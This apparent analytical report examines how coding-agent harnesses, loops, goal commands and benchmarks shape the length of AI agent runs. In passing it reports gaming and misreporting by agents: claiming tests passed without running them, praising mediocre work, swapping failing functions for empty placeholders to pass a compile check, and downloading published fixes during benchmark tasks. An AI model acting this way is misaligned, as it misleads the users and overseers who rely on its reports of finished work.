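The check can be a script, a single call to a model, or a separate agent that reads files and runs commands. By default, a script times out after ten minutes and a checking agent after 60 seconds, so the 12-minute test suite in earlier examples would need a longer limit with either.

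Stop hooks run when the agent finishes a response, whether or not the task is complete. A hook that keeps the agent working whenever tests fail would therefore do so even if the agent had stopped to ask the user a question in plain text. This would lengthen the run and force the agent to guess the answer. Stop hooks don't run when the user interrupts.

### Goal commands

Anthropic built Claude Code's goal command on the same mechanism. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user types a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing, and the agent starts work. After each final reply, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent receives the reason and continues.

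The small model can't run commands or read files, so it can judge only what appears in the conversation. If an agent claimed that the tests had passed but never ran them, the small model might accept the claim. Users can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the small model judges that from the conversation as well. A step cap is more reliable because the harness counts the steps.

In Codex, the goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. Codex continues only when the session is idle, no message from the user is waiting and some of the budget remains. Its instructions require the model to check the goal against evidence, such as test output, before marking it complete. When the budget runs out, which OpenAI does not treat as completion, the agent is supposed to stop substantive work, summarize its progress and name the next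 step.

In Codex, the model that did the work therefore also decides whether it has finished. An engineer at Anthropic who built harnesses for long app-building projects found that agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is mediocre. Making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the agent critical of itself, but the evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find real problems, decide they didn't matter and approve the work, so either design can end a run too early.

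Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal*, reports a bug that could make a long-running goal lose its continuation prompt after a compaction, and recommends several small goals with tight budgets.

All of these commands are recent. Codex got its goal command on April 30, 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*. Claude Code got its own in May, according to *The /goal Command*, an unofficial course by claude-core. The rise in Claude Code's longest runs had happened by January 2026, so the goal command can't have caused it, but loops that users wrote themselves could have contributed.

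### Scheduled wake-ups

Claude Code's loop command sends the agent the same prompt at intervals, for example to check every five minutes whether a deployment has finished. VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Code's /loop Command* dates the command to March 2026. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* explains that users can set the interval or let the agent choose a delay of one minute to one hour after each check. A scheduled prompt never interrupts a run. If several come due while the agent is busy, it gets the prompt once when it becomes idle.

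An agent that sets its own intervals can end the loop when the task is complete. If it neither ends the loop nor schedules another check, the harness wakes it once more about 20 minutes later, then makes no further attempts. Loops with a fixed interval continue until the user cancels them or seven days pass. The limit used to be three days, according to the training site Panaversity. For a two-minute check that runs every hour, the longer limit raises the total work from 2.4 hours to 5.6 hours with the same model.

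Claude Code can also automatically resume a task paused by a subscription limit once the allowance resets. If the reset happens while the user's computer has been asleep for more than about 30 minutes, the harness waits for the user to press a key before continuing. A usage limit that once ended a run might now only pause it for several hours.

### Fresh agents

In its simplest form, the Ralph loop, named after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*, is a script that starts an agent with a fixed prompt, waits for it to exit and starts another with the same prompt. The new agent has no memory of the last one, but the files have changed, so the same prompt leads to different work. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer could build a working version in an evening with a script and a data file.

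Other harnesses start with a planner. In the design from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025), a first agent turns a request, such as building a copy of Slack, into files for later sessions. According to AI Engineer's (2026) write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, these are a list of features, a progress file, a code repository and a setup script. Each feature has a flag for whether it passes its tests. Later sessions begin by reading the progress file and work on one feature at a time.

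These files have the same weakness as summaries. If a session marks a broken feature as passing, later sessions have no reason to return to it. Anthropic's team stored the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, but they can still make a bad edit.

### One long session or many fresh ones

Compaction leaves an agent with a summary, while a fresh session starts a new agent with any notes the previous one wrote and the files as it left them.

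Starting a fresh session can use almost the same number of tokens per useful step as compaction. In the earlier example, the model reads 10.6 million tokens for each 100-step window after a compaction, including the summarizing call. In a fresh session, it reads about the same number over 107 steps. If the new agent spends five steps reading the progress file and looking around, 102 steps remain for work, and the tokens read per useful step are within 2% of the figure for compaction. If it spends 20 steps because it has to start the app and rerun the tests, it reads about 15% more tokens per useful step.

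Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction alone did not solve the problem, so the harness had to start fresh sessions, which added complexity, token use and delay. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so an Anthropic engineer removed the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" by that point.

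Neither post gives success rates for the two methods, so the evidence is an engineering team's experience rather than a controlled comparison. The behavior may also depend on the harness, since the newer Claude Opus 5.5 often answered early in Devoto and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic's change shows why the causes of longer runs are hard to separate. Individual sessions went from building a single feature to building a whole app. The harness change made the sessions longer, but the engineer could make that change only because the model had improved.

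A third option is an archive that the agent can reread, like the one in NVIDIA's NOOA harness. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service for running agents, the harness writes every event to such a log. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event.

### A loop and its exit tests

This loop starts a fresh agent up to eight times, with 45 minutes for each session. The limits are examples.

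```
rounds = 0
spent = 0
stalled = 0
best = number of tests that pass now

repeat:
    run a new agent with the prompt and progress file (45 minutes at most)
    rounds = rounds + 1
    spent = spent + cost of this session
    passing = number of tests that pass now

    if all the original tests pass:  stop, "success"
    if rounds >= 8:                  stop, "maximum rounds"
    if spent >= $40:                 stop, "money spent"

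    if passing > best:
        best = passing
        stalled = 0
    else:
        stalled = stalled + 1
    if stalled >= 2:                 stop, "no progress"
```

The success test runs before the round limit check so that a loop that succeeds in its eighth and final round isn't logged as having run out of rounds.

**Success.** Without a success test, the loop keeps sending agents to work on finished code until another limit stops it, and they might make the code worse. The Anthropic engineer, who ran 5 to 15 rounds of design work at a time, regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so it's worth saving the result of every round. Agents can also pass a weak test without doing the work. When Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate a large program into another language, he asked for code that compiled, and the agents replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders.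 The loop above counts the original tests so that an agent can't succeed by deleting some.

**Maximum rounds.** Some tests can never pass, for example because they need a password the agent doesn't have. The agent might still fix some other small thing every round, which would satisfy the progress test. Without a maximum, the loop would continue until the money ran out.

**Money spent.** The cost of a round can vary greatly, especially if agents start subagents, so eight rounds could cost $10 or $1,000. The loop above checks spending only between sessions. If each session costs $6, the loop stops after the seventh, at $42. A session that went badly wrong could overshoot by much more, so each session also needs its own budget.

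A **no-progress test** keeps the loop from restarting agents that are stuck. Without it, eight rounds like the stuck 80-step runs in *Knowing When to Stop* would waste 640 steps. But a strict test can also end useful work, since an agent might spend a whole session reorganizing code before any new tests pass, so the example allows one round without improvement.

The built-in commands have a narrower test for progress, which is whether the agent makes tool calls. Codex does not continue automatically after a continuation with no tool calls, and Claude Code stops a goal after several replies in a row without any. These checks catch an agent that only writes text, but they miss one that keeps repeating the same failing command, because each attempt counts as a tool call.

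### Where the clock starts and stops

If the loop above runs all eight sessions for the full 45 minutes each, timing the sessions separately gives eight 45-minute runs, while timing the loop gives one six-hour run. If a schedule started the sessions an hour apart instead, the work would still take six hours, but 7 hours and 45 minutes would pass between the first start and the last stop.

If a person typed "keep going" seven times, most measurers would count eight runs, because a user's message starts a new one. Having a script send those messages instead could raise the measured run length from 45 minutes to six hours without any change in the model or the work.

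A few loops can change the statistics for the longest runs. Suppose a log has 10,000 runs, of which 96 are 45-minute sessions from twelve of these loops, eight per loop, and the rest are shorter. The 99.9th percentile of run length is about 45 minutes. If the measurer counts each loop as one run, the log has 9,916 runs, and twelve of them last six hours. The 99.9th percentile is now six hours, but the median barely moves.

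Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how to count continuations. The goal page describes each one as a new turn, Anthropic's word for a run. The hooks guide describes the same mechanism as a single turn that continues until the hook allows it to end. A goal that sends the agent back four times produces five turns by the first description and one by the second. Comparing usage figures requires knowing which convention each one follows.

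The timer on a Claude Code goal includes time the agent spends waiting for background work, but it resets when the user resumes a closed session. If a goal ran for four hours before the user closed the session and two hours after resuming it, the timer would show two hours.

Background work also creates runs that no user asked for. When a background command finishes, the harness gives the agent the result as a new turn. If the command is still running after 30 minutes, the harness has the agent check on it, then check again an hour later and every two hours after that. In an idle interactive session, the harness starts at most three checks before it waits for the user. Versions before 2.1.246 had no such cap, so a hung command could have produced many more short runs.

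### How long sessions lasted in the Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the longest agent projects documented in detail. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, from May 3 to May 14, 2026, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

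The project took 11 days, but Sumner does not say how long any single session lasted. He used about 50 workflows, which are Claude Code scripts that start many agents and pass work between them. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows so that they would judge the code independently.

His figures allow a rough estimate of session length in the translation phase. If each of the 1,448 files took four separate sessions, there were 5,792 sessions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this phase at about two days. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, and 64 agents working nonstop for two days would supply 3,072 hours, or about 32 minutes per session. The average would be lower if fewer than 64 agents were usually working, and higher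 if a session handled several files. The two-day figure is also approximate, and the article differs from Sumner on another number, giving 1,600 compiler errors where he gives 16,000. Still, the average session in this phase was probably closer to half an hour than to a day.

Sumner writes that Claude Code kept 64 agents running for 11 days, but elsewhere in the post he gives 64 as the peak, so the total was probably less than 704 days of agent work. He supervised for most of the 11 days, reading the output and telling Claude how to change the workflows when something went wrong.

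The length of the project also depends on which event counts as its end. On May 9, when 99.8% of the tests passed on at least one platform, devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* called it a six-day port. kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, counted 10 days of commits (saved changes to the code). Sumner's 11 days end when he merged the new code into Bun's main version, and his team kept working on it afterward.

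## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Researchers can separate the effect of the harness from that of the model by giving one model the same tasks in different harnesses. Li and colleagues switched compaction on and off, and Gao and Peng varied only the cap. Others have swapped the whole harness. Most of these experiments measure how many tasks the agent solves. Some also count steps or tokens, and only a few measure how long the runs take.

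### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measured most of its time horizons with two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and takes another. For each action in Triframe, an advisor agent suggests a strategy, several actor agents each propose an action, and several rater agents compare the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

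In February 2026, METR reported a test of whether product harnesses, which companies have optimized for their own models, do better than METR's own harnesses. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR probably compared each product with the stronger of its own harnesses for that model.

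To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes a person, mostly by timing contractors. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. A few lucky successes can shift the result, so METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the time horizons. After many draws, it counts how often each harness had the longer time horizon.

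Suppose Claude Code failed only the fifth of five tasks and ReAct failed only the fourth. They would tie on the full set, but a draw that included the fourth task twice and left out the fifth would put Claude Code ahead, and the opposite draw would put ReAct ahead.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which somewhat favors Triframe, but a conventional significance test would require a figure below 2.5%. The test found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex, though it could have missed a modest one.

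METR also checked whether the token budget had limited Claude Code's results. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt in both harnesses, and its results in Claude Code were still improving somewhat near the end of that budget. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. The runs may still have gotten longer, since the agent could have used the extra tokens without solving more tasks.

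METR gives several reasons for caution:

- Its versions of the product harnesses still had rough edges. Extra instructions not to give up early might have improved the results moderately.
- GPT-5-Codex, a model that OpenAI adapted for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did. METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.
- People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but nobody answers the agent in METR's tasks.

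GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report and an offer to do something else, such as committing its changes. In an unattended test, nobody replies, so the run ends there. A harness built for conversation can therefore produce shorter runs from the same model, even if the agent would have continued after a one-word reply.

An earlier METR evaluation found a larger difference. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness and less than an hour in Codex. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's. These comparisons are rough because METR could not use identical tasks in each harness. The results are still surprising, because OpenAI trained this model to work through compaction and sold it for use in Codex. METR suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work from its test tasks.

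### Why CORE-Bench gave a different answer

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent sets up the software, runs it and answers questions about the output. The benchmark's developers built a harness called CORE-Agent to compare models on equal terms. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports the results they got with Claude Code instead.

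| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The older Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent harness but far lower in Claude Code.

These figures predate corrections to the scoring. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on those results. When all three results were identical, the range was a single value, so the scorer rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation. The developers regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and removed a task that depended on a dataset no longer online. This raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%.

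Kapoor gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so comparing its 42% with the corrected 95% would mix two ways of scoring. But the corrections probably don't explain the gap. A score of 95% with two failures implies about 40 tasks, so the eight corrected tasks account for roughly 20 points. Even if Opus 4.5 had also given acceptable answers to all eight in CORE-Agent, its score would have risen only to about 60%.

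Kapoor suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. METR's result fits the second explanation better, because Opus 4.5 did as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code. METR used different tasks, however, so tuning could still matter for work like CORE-Bench's. The large gap may be due more to weaknesses in CORE-Agent than to strengths in Claude Code.

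### How much changes when nothing changes

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so they repeated many of the runs with the same settings and used the variation as a baseline for comparison. They cut off internet access because, in early tests, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

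On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three attempts with Claude Code. It solved 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. If results on CORE-Bench vary as much, Opus 4.1's deficit of almost 10 points in Claude Code could be due to chance. The 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 is much too large to be explained by chance.

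Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. It solved the same number of the 45 problems as in the current version, give or take one. A year of changes to the harness therefore made no visible difference to success on these tasks, although it might on work too long for the old version to handle. They also cite a test of 35 consecutive releases of another harness with the same model, in which success did not improve significantly but token use nearly doubled.

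Some differences between harnesses did come from limits on the run:

- **Length of a response.** Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, on a larger set of 445 tasks. OpenCode ended the run when a response reached the maximum length. This happened in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 runs but prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which could still be chance.
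- **Context window.** In one set of 45 runs, mini-SWE-agent lost 11 because it has no compaction. Most were on tasks that the other harnesses also failed, so compaction would probably have lengthened these runs without rescuing many of them.
- **Elapsed time.** Nine OpenCode runs hit a 96-minute timeout, and six of them failed. Claude Code had up to ten hours on the same tasks. With the same ten-hour limit, OpenCode had no timeouts, but the number of tasks it solved changed by only one.

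In the timeout experiment, a longer limit let the agent keep working but barely improved its success.

Claude Code also had a longer limit because each of its steps took about twice as long on the researchers' own server. Its prompts made poor use of the server's cache, so the server recomputed results it could have reused. This interaction between harness and server could double the time taken by the model's part of a run, even with the same model and number of steps.

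### Steps, tokens and cost

Steps, tokens and cost can all substitute for elapsed time, but changing the harness can raise one while lowering another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104, but they solved about the same number of the 45 tasks. Mini-SWE-agent solved 22, and Claude Code solved 21 and 23 in two attempts.

With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the two harnesses took about the same number of steps, but Claude Code cost almost twice as much per task. Claude Code kept the model's reasoning in the history and sent longer instructions and tool descriptions with every step. These came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

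Longer instructions leave less of a token budget for work. Suppose the history grows by 500 tokens a step and the budget is 2.5 million tokens. By the formula in the section on caps, an agent that starts with 16,600 tokens could take 72 steps, while one that starts with 800 could take 98. The same token budget can therefore allow runs of different lengths, which is why METR's check with 32 million tokens was worthwhile.

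Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported a much larger difference in tokens. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Every run had a 15-minute timeout. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a 40-step cap, but the test software offered no way to set one for OpenCode.

| Harness | Model | Tasks solved | Average steps | Tokens per solved task |
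|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 48% | 18.0 | 28,142 |
| Goose | MiniMax | 38% | 25.3 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen | 50% | 26.0 | 841,201 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax | 46% | 24.2 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 50% | 21.7 | 1,147,740 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 46% | 27.5 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though the number of steps was similar. With the same model, success differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance.

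The 40-fold ratio is probably too high. Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks with Qwen, so 28,142 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 per step. An agent that rereads its instructions and history at every step should use far more. Even mini-SWE-agent, with its very short instructions, sends 800 tokens, not counting history. Goose may be counting each token only once, no matter how often the model rereads it.

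If so, and the history grew evenly to 13,500 tokens over 18 steps, the model would have read about 128,000 tokens per run. OpenCode averaged about 574,000, four to five times as many. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible cause of the gap, but they consider the ratio reliable because Goose reports a total. The largest cost difference in Liu and Han's tests was also about fourfold.

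### How the runs ended

Vats and Golev argue that each harness has its own pattern of failures, which appears with both models. When they sorted the 50 runs in each combination of harness and model, a "reasoning" failure usually meant that the agent stopped when it was stuck, and a "verification" failure meant that it accepted a wrong solution.

| How the run ended | Goose, Qwen | Goose, MiniMax | OpenCode, Qwen | OpenCode, MiniMax | OpenHands-SDK, Qwen | OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax |
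|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 23 | 17 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Reasoning failure | 20 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Verification failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Timeout | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Step cap | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hang | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The categories are approximate. The solved counts are up to two tasks lower than the published success rates imply, and some OpenHands-SDK runs that reached the step cap appear under "hang" because they also produced an error.

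The pattern is clearest for verification failures, which occurred only in OpenHands-SDK. It is weaker for step caps and timeouts. OpenHands-SDK reached the step cap eight times with Qwen and nine with MiniMax, but Goose had one step-cap failure with Qwen and eight with MiniMax. OpenCode had twice as many timeouts with MiniMax as with Qwen. The model therefore affects how often runs reach the limits that the harness sets.

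OpenCode also had more idle steps, in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command. It averaged about two per task, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. Idle steps make the user wait, but two of them in a run of about 22 steps can't explain a large difference in token use.

The step caps make the harnesses' average step counts hard to compare. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 steps, and the longest took almost 70. A 40-step cap would have shortened those runs, and Goose's average would probably be higher without its cap. The 15-minute timeout also hides how long the slowest runs in all three harnesses would have lasted.

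### Tests that timed the agent

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured time directly. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. The first harness was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that reviewed progress. The third wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a fresh context.

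The table gives averages across the five models for the harder of the two question levels. The times cover only attempts that finished without an error.

| Harness | Tool calls | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.0 | 151 seconds |
| Planner, actor and rater | 8.8 | 115 seconds |
| Planner, then executor | 6.4 | 93 seconds |

ReAct made 3.4 times as many tool calls as the planner-then-executor design but took only 1.6 times as long. Its runs averaged about 7 seconds per tool call, compared with about 15 for the other design. Counting tool calls would therefore exaggerate the difference in run length.

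ReAct's runs were longer, but all five models scored higher at this level in a harness with a planner, actor and rater, although the advantage for the Google and OpenAI models could be chance. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role harness. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault at the provider. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

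The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser, while the others had a search tool, and browsing page by page takes more calls. The difference in time may therefore come from the tools as much as from the loop. The two structured harnesses had the same tools, so comparing them is fairer. The planner-then-executor design was 19% faster on average than the other, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it also scored higher, 86.0% to 75.2%.

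Starace is mainly concerned with elicitation, the work evaluators do to get the best performance out of a model. A test in a poor harness can understate what the model can do. METR acknowledges this in its original paper on time horizons and treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

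Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports a much larger difference in time. An engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple video games. One agent working alone finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. A harness with a planner, a builder and an evaluator took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game with some flaws.

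The run was 18 times as long with the same model and the same one-sentence request, but the harness's planner expanded that request into 16 features, including sound, animation and an AI assistant. The comparison therefore can't separate the extra time spent on the original request from the time spent on the added features. Giving the single agent the same feature list would have separated the two. Anthropic also reports only one run of each kind. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) presents the harness as an expensive experiment, not an efficient way to build an application.

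For a later run, the engineer simplified the harness and used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a music production program. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| Building, round 1 | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Checking, round 1 | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Building, round 2 | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Checking, round 2 | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
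| Building, round 3 | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Checking, round 3 | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The builder first handed over its work after about 2 hours 12 minutes, including planning. The run lasted another 98 minutes because the harness checked the result and sent the builder back to work. Checking took 25 of those minutes, and building took the rest. Without the evaluator, the run would have been 43% shorter, and the program would have lacked features the evaluator found missing, such as moving clips along the timeline.

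This run can't be compared directly with the six-hour one because the model, harness and task all differed. In the six-hour run, the harness divided the work into ten short phases. The later harness didn't, and Opus 4.6 built coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic removed the phases because it expected the new model to manage without them, much as it had already dropped the context resets.

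### Why a longer run is not a longer time horizon

The calculation of a time horizon does not use the agent's own elapsed time, so one model can have the same time horizon in two harnesses even if its runs last four times as long in one of them.

Triframe's advisor, actors and raters work one stage after another, so each action needs at least three rounds of model calls. If every round took 10 seconds, each action would take 30 seconds of model time, compared with 10 in ReAct. A run with the same number of actions would therefore take longer, but the time horizon would improve only if the agent solved more or harder tasks.

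OpenAI reported runs of more than 24 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. The figures don't conflict, because OpenAI timed the agent and METR measured the difficulty of the tasks.

The table compares run length and success across harnesses in the tests that reported both.

| Test | Shorter runs | Longer runs | Ratio | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
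| Vats and Golev, Qwen | Goose, 18.0 steps | OpenHands-SDK, 26.0 steps | 1.4 | 48% and 50% |
| Vats and Golev, MiniMax | OpenHands-SDK, 24.2 steps | OpenCode, 27.5 steps | 1.1 | 46% in both |
| Liu and Han, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code, 104 steps | mini-SWE-agent, 141 steps | 1.4 | About the same |
| Starace, five models | Planner, actor and rater, 115 seconds | ReAct, 151 seconds | 1.3 | Higher in the shorter runs |
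| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | One agent, 20 minutes | Planner, builder and evaluator, 6 hours | 18 | Only the longer run produced a playable game |

Changing the harness while keeping the task fixed made runs 10% to 40% longer in these comparisons, with little or no gain in success. The 18-fold increase came from a harness that enlarged the task and sent the agent back to work after it had stopped. This suggests that ordinary differences between harnesses have a modest effect on run length, while planners and evaluators can have a very large one. However, the evidence for the large effect is a single pair of runs, and the tasks in the other tests were probably too short to show one.

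None of these tests timed an old and a new version of the same harness on long tasks with one model. Liu and Han's comparison with a year-old version of Claude Code comes closest, but they report the number of tasks solved, not how long the agent worked.

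## What usage data show and how to divide the growth

Usage data can show how long runs have become, but they give only indirect evidence about the causes, because people choose their own tasks and settings and companies update the model and the harness at the same time. The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which found that typical Claude Code runs had grown almost no longer, while the longest had nearly doubled in length.

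### Claude Code from October 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic's study, published on February 18, 2026, covers all interactive use of Claude Code. The median run length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell to about 42 minutes after mid-January.

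A harness change that made every step take 80% longer is unlikely to explain this pattern by itself, because the median run would have lasted 80% longer too. Either the cause acted mainly on long runs, or something else shortened typical ones. Anthropic thinks growth in the number of users may have held the lower percentiles steady, since newcomers give Claude less latitude. In that case, typical runs could have grown longer among existing users.

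Anthropic suggests two reasons for the later decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

A rough calculation shows that new users alone could have caused the decline. It uses an estimate of how quickly runs become rarer as they get longer, from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's report on its customers' use of Claude Code. In that data, 1% of runs exceeded 27 minutes and 0.1% exceeded 94 minutes. The share of runs fell tenfold when the length they had to exceed rose 3.5-fold, so doubling that length cuts the share roughly fourfold.

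If the newcomers had doubled the number of runs but added no long ones, the share of runs over 45 minutes would have halved, and the 99.9th percentile would have fallen to 45/√2, or about 32 minutes. The actual decline was much smaller, so some newcomers probably had long runs too, or the earlier users' longest runs kept growing.

The study leaves out runs that scripts start without a person present. In a later report, Anthropic calls this kind of use "a substantial share of activity". Many of the longest runs are probably unattended, so the study may understate how much long runs have grown.

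### Why runs stopped

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in 500,000 completed runs and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
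| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | They changed what they wanted | 5% |

The harness can affect several of these reasons for stopping. A developer who sets up credentials in advance removes one of them. Anthropic says that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also affect how often Claude stops to ask. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

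The table has no row for timeouts, step caps or exhausted subscription allowances, so it doesn't directly show how often a limit ended a run. The published figures therefore can't show how many of the longest runs would have continued under looser limits.

### Users' trust and skill

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of runs for people with around 10 sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

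These figures compare different people as well as different amounts of experience. They include only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Automatic approval can also make a measured run longer or shorter. Suppose a job takes 40 steps of 15 seconds, or ten minutes, and ten of the steps need approval. If the user takes 30 seconds to approve each one and that wait counts toward the run, the run lasts 15 minutes, and automatic approval cuts it to ten. If each approval request ends the run instead, the job appears as eleven runs averaging just under a minute, and automatic approval joins them into one run of ten minutes.

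Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If each intervention adds one break to a session, the average stretch of uninterrupted work would grow by about half, even if sessions stayed the same length. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, or because it gave them less to correct.

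Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to isolating the user's contribution. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Each prompt led to about five actions by Claude in typical novice sessions, compared with about 12 in expert sessions.

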